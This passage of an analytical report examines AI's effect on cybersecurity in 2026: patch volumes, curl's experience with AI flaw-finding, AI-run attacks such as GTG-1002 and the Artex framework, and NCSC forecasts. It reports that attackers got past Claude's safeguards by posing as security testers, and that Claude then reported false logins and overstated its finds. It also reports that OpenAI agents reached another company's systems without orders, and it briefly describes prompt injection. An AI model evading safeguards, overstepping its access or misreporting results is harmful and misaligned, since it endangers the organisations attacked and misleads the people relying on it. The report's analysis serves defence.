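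Britain's NCSC issued a similar warning in early May. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" of technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when makers put off work on their products.

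Microsoft's customers soon had more fixes to install. The company published 200 flaws in June, along with fixes for 360 in browsers, about ten times the usual monthly number for browsers. For July, Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 new flaws, plus about 480 in browsers, while HotHardware's *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes* used a different method and counted 570. September's release had nearly 1,000 fixes. By then Microsoft had released more fixes in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026). In Mosk's data, Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from about 28 flaws a month before April to more than 700 a month between June and September.

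The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had a high CVE count long before Mythos Preview. It accounts for about 18,000 of the CVEs in Mosk's data, an average of more than 500 a month since the start of 2024. HotHardware reports that the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, has accepted AI as a useful tool but tightened the rules for submissions.

These counts exaggerate the work for users. Windows users install most of a month's fixes in one bundle, and Microsoft itself repairs the flaws in its online services. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told CyberScoop (2026) in September that AI was creating "larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". He meant that the number of flaws likely to affect most organisations was still low, which fits Mosk's finding that attackers used no more flaws than before. Organisations still have more work to do,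 because someone at each one has to work out which fixes are urgent, and larger bundles take longer to test.

### Why fixes look no slower

Mosk found no sign that the flood of flaws had slowed repairs. Across 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' finds to software makers, the Glasswing firms were at least as quick as before relative to other vendors. The estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which package Linux for users, still took a median of one day to issue a fix for a published Glasswing flaw.

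This is compatible with a severe shortage of people to write fixes, because a flaw normally enters the public record only when its fix is ready. A firm that used to find and fix 30 flaws a month might find 300 with a strong model but have only enough engineers to fix 65. Its published count would more than double, and if it handled the newest or most serious reports first, those 65 fixes would arrive as quickly as before. The other 235 flaws each month would join a queue that no public record shows.

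The number of flaws still waiting to be fixed is unknown. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies that his 13 firms published only about 470 extra flaws a month. Mosk concludes that limited capacity to fix flaws may be holding up the ones that are still secret. Part of the difference has other causes. About 50 partners contributed to the larger figure, and flaws in a company's own online services often never get a CVE number. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but published no CVEs in April or May.

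The Zero Day Initiative's reports also run only to June, so they exclude Microsoft's largest releases. The Glasswing firms are among the richest software makers, whereas volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that Anthropic scanned. Both findings can therefore be right about different software.

Neither measures the last stage, when users install the fix. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the data-transfer tool curl, gives an example in *There’s a libcurl.dll in my system32*. IT staff at a large American power company found an outdated copy of curl's code on their Windows machines and asked the project to upgrade it. Stenberg could not help because another program had installed the file, and only that program's maker could replace it safely. Thousands of Windows programs include such copies. In the race model, that is a long patch lag even if curl's developers repair a flaw within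 days.

### What curl's maintainers found

Curl is a hard test for any tool that looks for flaws, because its developers have checked it heavily for decades. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened when someone with access ran Mythos Preview on curl's 178,000 lines of code in May. The developers expected a long list of flaws, but the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing".

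He was cautious about that verdict because earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs and he had seen only one scan of one program. The next release, in June, fixed 18 flaws, a record for curl, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. People found them in a wider effort after the Mythos scan, so that scan had probably missed most of them. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits also spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. According to an email Stenberg sent on 12 June, the maintainers had by then confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

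Results from a later Anthropic service help explain the disagreement. In November the company's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 per cent, described a real problem, almost exactly the rate Anthropic gave in May for its checked open-source findings. But only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. Anthropic's count of real flaws and Stenberg's scepticism can both be accurate, because most of the real problems were ones that no user had run into and that an attacker could do little with.

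Curl is probably near the low end for the number of serious flaws left to find. Stenberg expects any project that has never used AI tools to find a huge number once it does. Even for curl, he announced an October release with fixes for 22 flaws in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The project had moved the release forward because one flaw was of high severity, only the third such flaw since 2021.

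The volume of reports burdened the maintainers even when the flaws were minor. By late May reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, more than one a day. For each one, someone has to check the claim, write a patch, trace when the mistake entered the code and draft a public notice. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on this. The project refused vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg thought the pause went well and knew of no resulting harm, though he accepted that it was too early to be sure. Curl now makes many reports public as soon as they arrive so that others can help, giving up secrecy for flaws it considers minor.

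### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Independent testers have mostly measured how well models exploit flaws, and Mythos Preview has a clear advantage at this. Mosk cites ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview on attacks against websites, called it a "significant step up".

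The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Mozilla made 271 repairs with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had made with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions of Firefox earlier. But it did not run both models on the same code with the same effort, and it had more practice by the second attempt. Curl's experience is biased in the opposite direction, because Mythos Preview searched its code after other tools had. A fair test would give each model the same unexamined program and the same budget, and count the flaws that a maintainer accepts as serious.

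Anthropic agrees with sceptics that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, although not the subtlest ones, but says these models are worse at exploiting them. If so, limiting access to Mythos Preview did more to keep attackers from exploiting flaws than from finding them. Defenders without access could also have started searching their own code at once with public tools.

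## Attacks already carried out with AI

Seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a group that the company calls GTG-1002 was using an earlier, publicly available Claude model to break into organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and published an account that November. It believed this was the first large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help.

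### GTG-1002

The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary security-testing software, and got past the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm. Claude then looked for weak points, wrote exploits, collected logins and sorted stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve an attack or choose which data to take.

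Anthropic reported a small number of successful intrusions. It closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected, but it named no victims and gave no estimate of the harm.

The model also reported logins that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

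If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because checking false claims takes time. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a model that sends thousands of routine requests accounts for most of the activity even if success depends on a few human decisions.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence" but did not publish its evidence for that either. It also had to correct its first announcement, which said the model made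 thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was often several per second.

These are good reasons to be cautious about the 80 to 90 per cent figure and the attribution, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic was admitting that spies had misused its own product. Other organisations have since observed similar attacks using other companies' models.

AI played a smaller part in another state-linked case from 2025. Ukrainian authorities found malware called LameHug that used a language model to write its commands, and they linked it to the Russian hacking group APT28, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). In 2026, AI companies' own agents also reached outside systems during tests, as in the Hugging Face incident, but no attacker had ordered this, so it is a different problem.

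### Artex

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own system for directing the model, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers could download one. Artex, the agentic offensive framework that the FBI warned about, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. The user connects it to another company's AI model and describes a goal in ordinary language.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes attacks since at least August on organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Some intruders gained privileged access, or administrator-level control, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI did not say how many did so. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that experts read this as the fastest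 case, not an average. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model than most of these attackers used, needed 5 hours and 18 minutes for its fastest run through AISI's Zero Energy range, so the quickest victims were probably easier targets than the range.

In one of the alert's two examples of harm, criminals seeking money attacked South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. According to International Business Times, the institutions lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication. The other example is the attack on the backup company with more than 2,250 clients, which the alert identifies as ConnectWise. The FBI says the attack gave the intruders access to the clients' systems, while International Business Times says only that they targeted those systems to try to steal data. Neither says how many clients lost anything.

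The ConnectWise intrusion is the closest of these cases to the systemic harm Anthropic warned about, because a single supplier provided a route into thousands of other organisations. The intruders wanted data, but a group that wanted to destroy the clients' systems could have done far more damage with the same access, as NotPetya did through a much smaller supplier.

DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the servers that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to their low cost, their abilities and their lack of noticeable safeguards when a user presents the work as security testing. This supports the argument by Zhuo and colleagues that attackers don't need the best AI if each attempt is cheap. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore have done little to prevent most of these attacks.

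Some attackers do not pay for their AI models. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign Amazon saw, thieves stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI services and used them to find more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Because stolen keys cover the computing costs of such an operation, the price of the model no longer limits how many attacks it can attempt.

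Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Artex's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. He removed the original from GitHub on 8 October, but by then other people had copied and translated it, and a paid version was available. Withdrawing a published tool evidently works no better than withdrawing an open-weight model.

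The number of people who use Artex for crime is unknown. The security company Censys found about 1,500 copies that anyone could reach over the internet, and the FBI's figure for early November was more than 1,600. Many of these could belong to legitimate testers. According to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*, about 10 per cent of the copies Censys found, or roughly 150, were on machines that also ran at least one tool common in cyberattacks, which is a clearer sign of bad intent. Other copies are hidden behind firewalls, so the true number could be much higher.

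CrowdStrike makes the largest claim about a single group. According to ITPro, it says that Vapor Panda, which it links to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 of its targets with Artex. If both figures are right, about 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded, whereas GTG-1002 breached a handful of its roughly 30 targets. But a "breach" can mean anything from one stolen password to control of a whole network, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

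### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected an intrusion on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. It told the public only on 19 November, after Politico had reported the attack. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then called the attack "an AI generated cyber campaign" that had misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026).

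The attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Staff had trouble entering leave or claiming medical costs, but TechRadar reports that they still received their salaries. The Commission had taken some applications offline as a precaution. It found no sign that the intruders had taken data about its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand.

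Four days after that statement, the Commission warned users of EU Academy, a website with courses for people outside the EU institutions, that someone had taken personal data, including names and email addresses. Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that Regnier did not say how many people were affected and would not confirm that the attack was under control. The first account of the harm was still incomplete a month after the Commission detected the intrusion.

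The Commission has not named the tool or the attackers. An unnamed EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the agency that protects the EU institutions' computers, had found that the attackers used Artex. In early November, CERT-EU said publicly only that Artex was "highly likely" to be behind AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects, without mentioning the Commission. The evidence that AI took part is fairly good, because the Commission said so after several weeks of investigation, but nobody has published a description of the intrusion, so the evidence on how much the AI did by itself is poor.

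### Britain's incident counts

On 3 November the head of Britain's NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Officials based the warning on the surge in newly found flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

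In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. It helped with 337 of the incidents, or about 18 per cent, and classed 80 as nationally significant, down from 429 and 204 respectively the previous year. Unless the agency changed how it counts, serious incidents became less common in the year when Mythos Preview appeared.

ITPro reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive messages or a stolen login. The NCSC had seen AI used in some real attacks, but none of that use enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary by the trade body techUK.

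In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency blamed frameworks such as Artex, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or with access that resellers provide illegally. Some victims suffered outages or lost control of systems, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

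None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. The NCSC also said that the frameworks give attackers no tool that a typical attacker would lack. But it said they do provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, adapt immediately when an attempt fails and cost little to run. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. So far, AI has therefore mostly increased the number of places an attacker can check. This fits Murphy and Stone's expectation that AI would end the protection that obscurity gave to badly defended organisations.

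The two NCSC statements can be reconciled because the annual figures stop on 31 August, just before the rise began. The November attacks also relied heavily on leaked logins and careless settings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Catalogues of exploited software flaws do not record such attacks. Mosk's finding that attackers did not exploit more flaws after April 2026 than before is therefore compatible with a large increase in AI-assisted break-ins.

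The NCSC gave no number for the "marked rise", and attackers might have switched to AI tools without attacking more often. The count of serious incidents could eventually show whether attacks have become more frequent. The agency helped with about 28 a month in the year to August, and chance could easily move a monthly total by five either way, so a 20 per cent increase would hardly stand out in a single month, though a doubling would be obvious.

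The attackers' speed makes them easy to detect because the frameworks send so many requests, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be quieter. The FBI agrees that Artex is noisy but points out that a fast attack may be over before defenders can organise a response. In one set of attempts it describes, the victim's security software blocked agents that were trying to reach the most important machines on the network. Easy detection mainly helps organisations that have automatic protection or staff on duty at the time.

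### The attack on Britain's benefits system

On the night of 26 November, two days after the NCSC's post, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion. It took many online services down as a precaution and confirmed two days later that it had been deliberately attacked, describing the incident as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

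Claimants could not use the website for universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, for six days after an AI-enabled cyber-attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down when the website returned, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Services for state pensions and child maintenance came back about a week after the attack, according to Head Topics' *DWP Systems Restore After AI Cyber Attack on Universal Credit*. During the disruption, the department moved 600 extra staff to its telephone lines and promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of it.

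The DWP said regular payments continued as normal. Some claimants reported missing or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), but the DWP said nothing indicated that the attack had caused them. Some of the affected systems held personal data, but by early December the DWP had found no evidence that the attackers took any.

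The attack could have been much worse. The DWP makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth £1.3 billion in total. If the attackers had stopped them for four days, about £5 billion would have arrived late, much of it owed to people with few savings. Most of the known harm came from the department's own decision to disconnect its services. That may have been the right choice, but it illustrates Chismon's point that defenders find it hard to respond without interrupting the work they are protecting.

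The evidence that attackers used AI is thinner in the attack on the British government than in the Commission's case. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated AI tools. Later in the same answer he said that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street's statement that day said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI, according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). By early December the government had not named a suspect, a tool or the agency that made the judgement. It also had not said whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself.

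Speed is weak evidence that an attack used AI, because hackers have used fast automatic tools for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of current attacks use AI agents, and that 90 per cent of those attacks look fast and automatic, as do 30 per cent of the others. The chance that a fast, automatic attack used AI would then be 60 per cent. Investigators therefore need more specific evidence, such as the attackers' files or records from an AI company. The government may have such evidence and be keeping it secret.

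### Fraud

Criminals can also use AI to deceive people without breaking into any computer. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were deepfakes, or AI-made imitations. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The company said its computer systems were unaffected, so faster patching would not have helped. A rule that staff must confirm large transfers by calling a known number might have prevented the fraud.

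Newer reports describe how attacks were carried out but not how much was lost. The Vanguard USA, for example, reports that Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which attackers used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

### What case reports miss

Victims often have reasons to keep quiet. The European Commission waited four weeks to confirm the attack on its systems, and did so only after a newspaper had reported it. It said that revealing its countermeasures could make them less effective, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The concern is reasonable, but it leaves the public record without the details that would most help other organisations and researchers. A private company that has lost no personal data may never have to disclose an attack.

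Even when an attack is public, investigators can usually see AI's part in it only under certain conditions:

| Evidence that attackers used AI | Example | Attackers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by an AI company | GTG-1002 | Anyone using another company's model or a downloaded one |
| Attackers' servers left open to the internet | Artex consoles | Anyone who hides their servers |
| Decoy systems that record intruders | Amazon's campaigns | Anyone who picks targets individually |
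| Speed and pattern of the activity | DWP | Anyone who works slowly |

These methods mostly catch careless or noisy attackers. A skilled spy who runs a downloaded model on private machines, moves slowly and attacks one chosen organisation would escape all of them. The public cases therefore reveal little about how the most capable groups use AI, and they may make AI-run attacks look easier to detect than they are.

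Observers can also see AI where there was none. The FBI issued its alert during a run of American outages that hit Microsoft 365, air traffic and several large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking any of them to Artex, and technical faults had caused several. Hackers also put malicious code on websites belonging to at least 178 organisations that week, but no official tied that attack to AI. Similarly, refrigerators warmed up in hundreds of French supermarkets in October and in dozens of Belgian ones in early November. When The Brussels Times reported on the cases, the cause in Belgium was unproven and nobody had confirmed a link between the French and Belgian cases.

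The people who publish cases have their own interests. Security companies sell protection, and agencies want organisations to improve their defences. Victims may find it less embarrassing to blame a new technology than to admit to poor security, but the NCSC said that good ordinary security could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen.

Several of the autumn reports also share sources. According to The Vanguard USA, the FBI's count of Artex consoles came from Censys. The FBI's alert also cites outside research for many of its other claims, and news outlets then repeated the alert. Ten articles about Artex may rest on two or three investigations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

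The reports seldom count failed attacks. Nobody has published how many organisations Artex users attacked without getting in, so its success rate is unknown. Breaking into 200 organisations after trying 1,000 would mean that defences often fail against cheap AI, whereas 200 out of a million would mean that ordinary security stops nearly all such attacks. AI companies could help to estimate the success rate from their records of how attackers used their models, but they have no such records when attackers run an open model on their own machines.

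## Security agencies' assessments and the effect on national security

Intelligence agencies can see some attacks that never become public, because they intercept communications and help victims in confidence. They publish their judgements but keep most of the evidence secret, so outsiders can check little of what they conclude. The NCSC, part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three assessments of how AI affects hacking, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The first two are old enough to compare with what has happened since.

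### What the probability words mean

The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and public material. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the May 2025 assessment, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, as Tech Monitor reported. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* explains that its probability words come from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share, in which each term stands for a range:

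| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A "realistic possibility" is therefore close to even odds, which is more than most readers would guess from the phrase. If the analysts judge well, events they call highly likely should fail to happen 10–20% of the time. The terms do not indicate how severe an event would be.

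### The Five Eyes statement

In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies jointly warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories included David Imbordino, the NSA's head of cybersecurity, and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, which protects American civilian networks.

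The statement used no probability scale, and "months" could mean three or eighteen. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would be broadly available to the public within the year. On that reading, the agencies were partly right a month later, when the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of July. The model could finish AISI's simulated corporate attack, but far less often than the strongest closed models, and it was much worse at building exploits.

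The agencies did not cite classified sources, and CyberScoop points out that outside experts had been making the same argument for months. The agencies also share intelligence, so their judgements are not independent. The statement is probably better evidence of what the five governments wanted company directors to do than of the threat itself. In it, the agencies said AI would exploit old systems, slow patching, needless internet connections, weak login controls and a lack of planning for incidents, and they told organisations to get the basics right.

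### Forecasts to 2028

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published on 3 November with the agency's annual review, covers the period to 2028. The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure in that period, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. It also considers it highly likely that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in cyber operations, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review, the NCSC says it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want.

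Accounts of these forecasts sometimes change or omit the probabilities. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says AI-powered malware will "likely" be part of such a ransomware attack, which on the yardstick lowers the forecast from 80–90 per cent to 55–75 per cent. The headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), an NCSC press release, describes the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and gives no probability.

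The ransomware forecast is also easier to fulfil than it sounds. Criminals already attack British infrastructure with ransomware, as in the 2024 attack that affected London hospitals, so the main new condition is that AI plays a part in the malware. The forecast sets no minimum level of harm, so a brief attack on one small hospital supplier would fulfil it, as would one that cut off power to a city.

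In June Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, announced a more worrying judgement, although the NCSC thinks it less probable. It is that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology, meaning old systems still in service, "at scale" across critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) and *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted his lecture, both report it. Help from unharmed neighbours limited past losses, and an attack on many operators at once would remove that help. These systems are also the hardest for their owners to repair, and Horne warned that flaws too expensive to fix in peacetime will certainly be too expensive to fix in a war.

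Horne also said that the NCSC had handled 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and that hostile states were behind about three-quarters of such attacks. Computer Weekly gives the period for the 200 incidents as January to May 2026, but Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г* gives it as the full year to May. The full year is more plausible, because 200 in five months would be 40 a month, and the NCSC helped with only about 28 incidents of all kinds a month in the year to August.

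### How the earlier forecasts turned out

One event can't refute a forecast of 30 per cent, and nine forecasts are too few to test whether the NCSC's percentages are accurate, but readers can still see which way events went. The table covers the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, and its May 2025 assessment.

| Date | Judgement | Term | Outcome by early December 2026 |
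|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI improves existing methods of attack | None | Held |
| 2024 | Capable groups sell AI tools to anyone who pays | Almost certain | Held |
| 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Unscorable |
| 2024 | Only groups with data, expertise and money make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Partly missed |
| 2025 | Everyone has AI for defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Held |
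| 2025 | Criminals get round the safeguards on AI models and testing tools | Highly likely | Held |
| 2025 | AI helps attackers exploit known flaws, and attacks on unpatched systems increase | Almost certain | First half held, second unclear |
| 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Unscorable |
| 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Disputable |

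The NCSC's most accurate forecasts were about how attackers would behave. In 2025 it expected most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models, as Artex users did with DeepSeek's. It also expected criminals to misuse security-testing tools, which closely matches the case of Artex. States have repurposed open models too. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining them for intelligence work instead of building their own. In 2026 the NCSC concluded that no AI use it had seen enabled a new class of attack. This supports its earlier forecasts, but the agency is assessing its own work, and "class of attack" is a broad term.

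The forecast about attack volume is hard to test because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. NCSC (2024) stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. Serious British incidents have since fallen from 204 a year to 80, but they could have fallen further without AI. The forecast about critical systems is also hard to test, because it depends on a lag in defences that the NCSC did not define.

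The NCSC's largest error was about who could use AI well. In January 2024 it thought that sophisticated uses would require high-quality training data and rare expertise. It expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" over two years in moving through a network they had entered, and novices none. Twenty months later the operators of GTG-1002 were using Claude to do this work. They were state hackers, as the NCSC would have expected, but used a commercial model and mostly open-source tools. The NCSC's assumption that there would be no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" does not explain the error, because GTG-1002 needed only a commercial model that had become better at coding.

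In May 2025 the agency again predicted that who benefited from AI would depend on expertise, and that only highly capable states would realize its full potential in advanced operations. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was writing exploits for engineers with no security training. So far, safeguards and restricted access have kept such help from most criminals, and the strongest tools have come from companies improving their general-purpose models.

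The NCSC's judgement on full automation is the hardest to assess. It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely "to 2027" and added, without giving a probability, that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". GTG-1002's operators did remain involved. Artex leaves more to the model, but the agencies describe its users exploiting familiar weaknesses, so those attacks hardly count as advanced.

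The closest public case is the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents obtained logins, found a previously unknown flaw and reached another company's live systems, without anyone ordering them to attack it. The case probably falls outside the NCSC's forecast, which was about hostile groups. If it does count, an event that the NCSC gave a 25 to 35 per cent chance happened within 14 months.

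Tests suggest that the unqualified statement about skilled people was out of date within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an NCSC post of 30 March 2026 on how public models performed in a simulated attack on a company. In 18 months the best of them had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt, though none had finished it. Mythos Preview finished AISI's comparable range the next month, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding in every run on a much harder one. The NCSC's language has changed accordingly, and its December post is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

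The May 2025 assessment also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The warning was right, but it was general enough to fit any missed forecast. The NCSC's record suggests that its forecasts to 2028 are reliable about the kind of attack to expect but may underestimate how quickly the skill will spread.

### Espionage

Spies can steal more documents than they have time to read. If a group copied a million documents and an analyst needed two minutes to judge each one, the job would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. An AI model could sort them in days, while any passwords in them still worked and any plans were still current. In 2024, the NCSC expected attackers to use AI this way, and the hacking group GTG-1002 has since used Claude to sort stolen data.

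A shortage of skilled staff also limits how many networks spies can explore. The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds attack went further into well under 1 per cent of the organisations that had installed their tampered update. They wanted to stay hidden, but they probably also lacked the people to follow up on every victim. AI agents would ease the staff shortage much more than the need for secrecy, because each additional intrusion is another chance of discovery.

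Operators also give attackers new ways in when they connect AI systems to their networks. In 2025 the NCSC considered it almost certain that this would give attackers more targets, especially in critical infrastructure. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in material that an AI system reads, and may then gain any access the system has to company data or industrial equipment.

### Volt Typhoon and hidden access

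In 2023 Microsoft linked a hacking group it named Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies published an advisory about the group's break-ins at American infrastructure. Britain co-signed it, according to NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*. The victims were communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them in Guam, a Pacific island with major American military bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

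The American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, partly because the targets included water companies, which hold few secrets worth stealing. China's foreign ministry said in April 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group with no link to the state. That is hard to believe, because the intruders stayed for years without demanding a ransom. Still, the evidence of their intentions is indirect, as nobody has seen them use their access to cause damage. The Straits Times notes that Beijing, Moscow and Tehran have repeatedly denied accusations of hostile hacking.

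AI probably had little to do with Volt Typhoon, and it could either help or hinder such operations. Defenders have about 260 weeks to notice an intruder who stays for five years. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the intruder each week, the intruder has about a 77 per cent chance of going undetected for the whole period. If better monitoring raises the weekly chance to 1 per cent, that falls to about 7 per cent. Hidden access prepared years ahead is therefore unusually vulnerable to improvements in defence.

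A state whose AI agents could break in within hours would have less need to gain access before a crisis, even to networks it had never entered. The NCSC's judgement about legacy technology matters most here, because a flaw that an operator leaves unfixed for years is almost as useful to an attacker as hidden access gained in advance. The state would probably still need to prepare early to learn how to cause lasting damage to a particular plant.

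### Military supply and the time to respond

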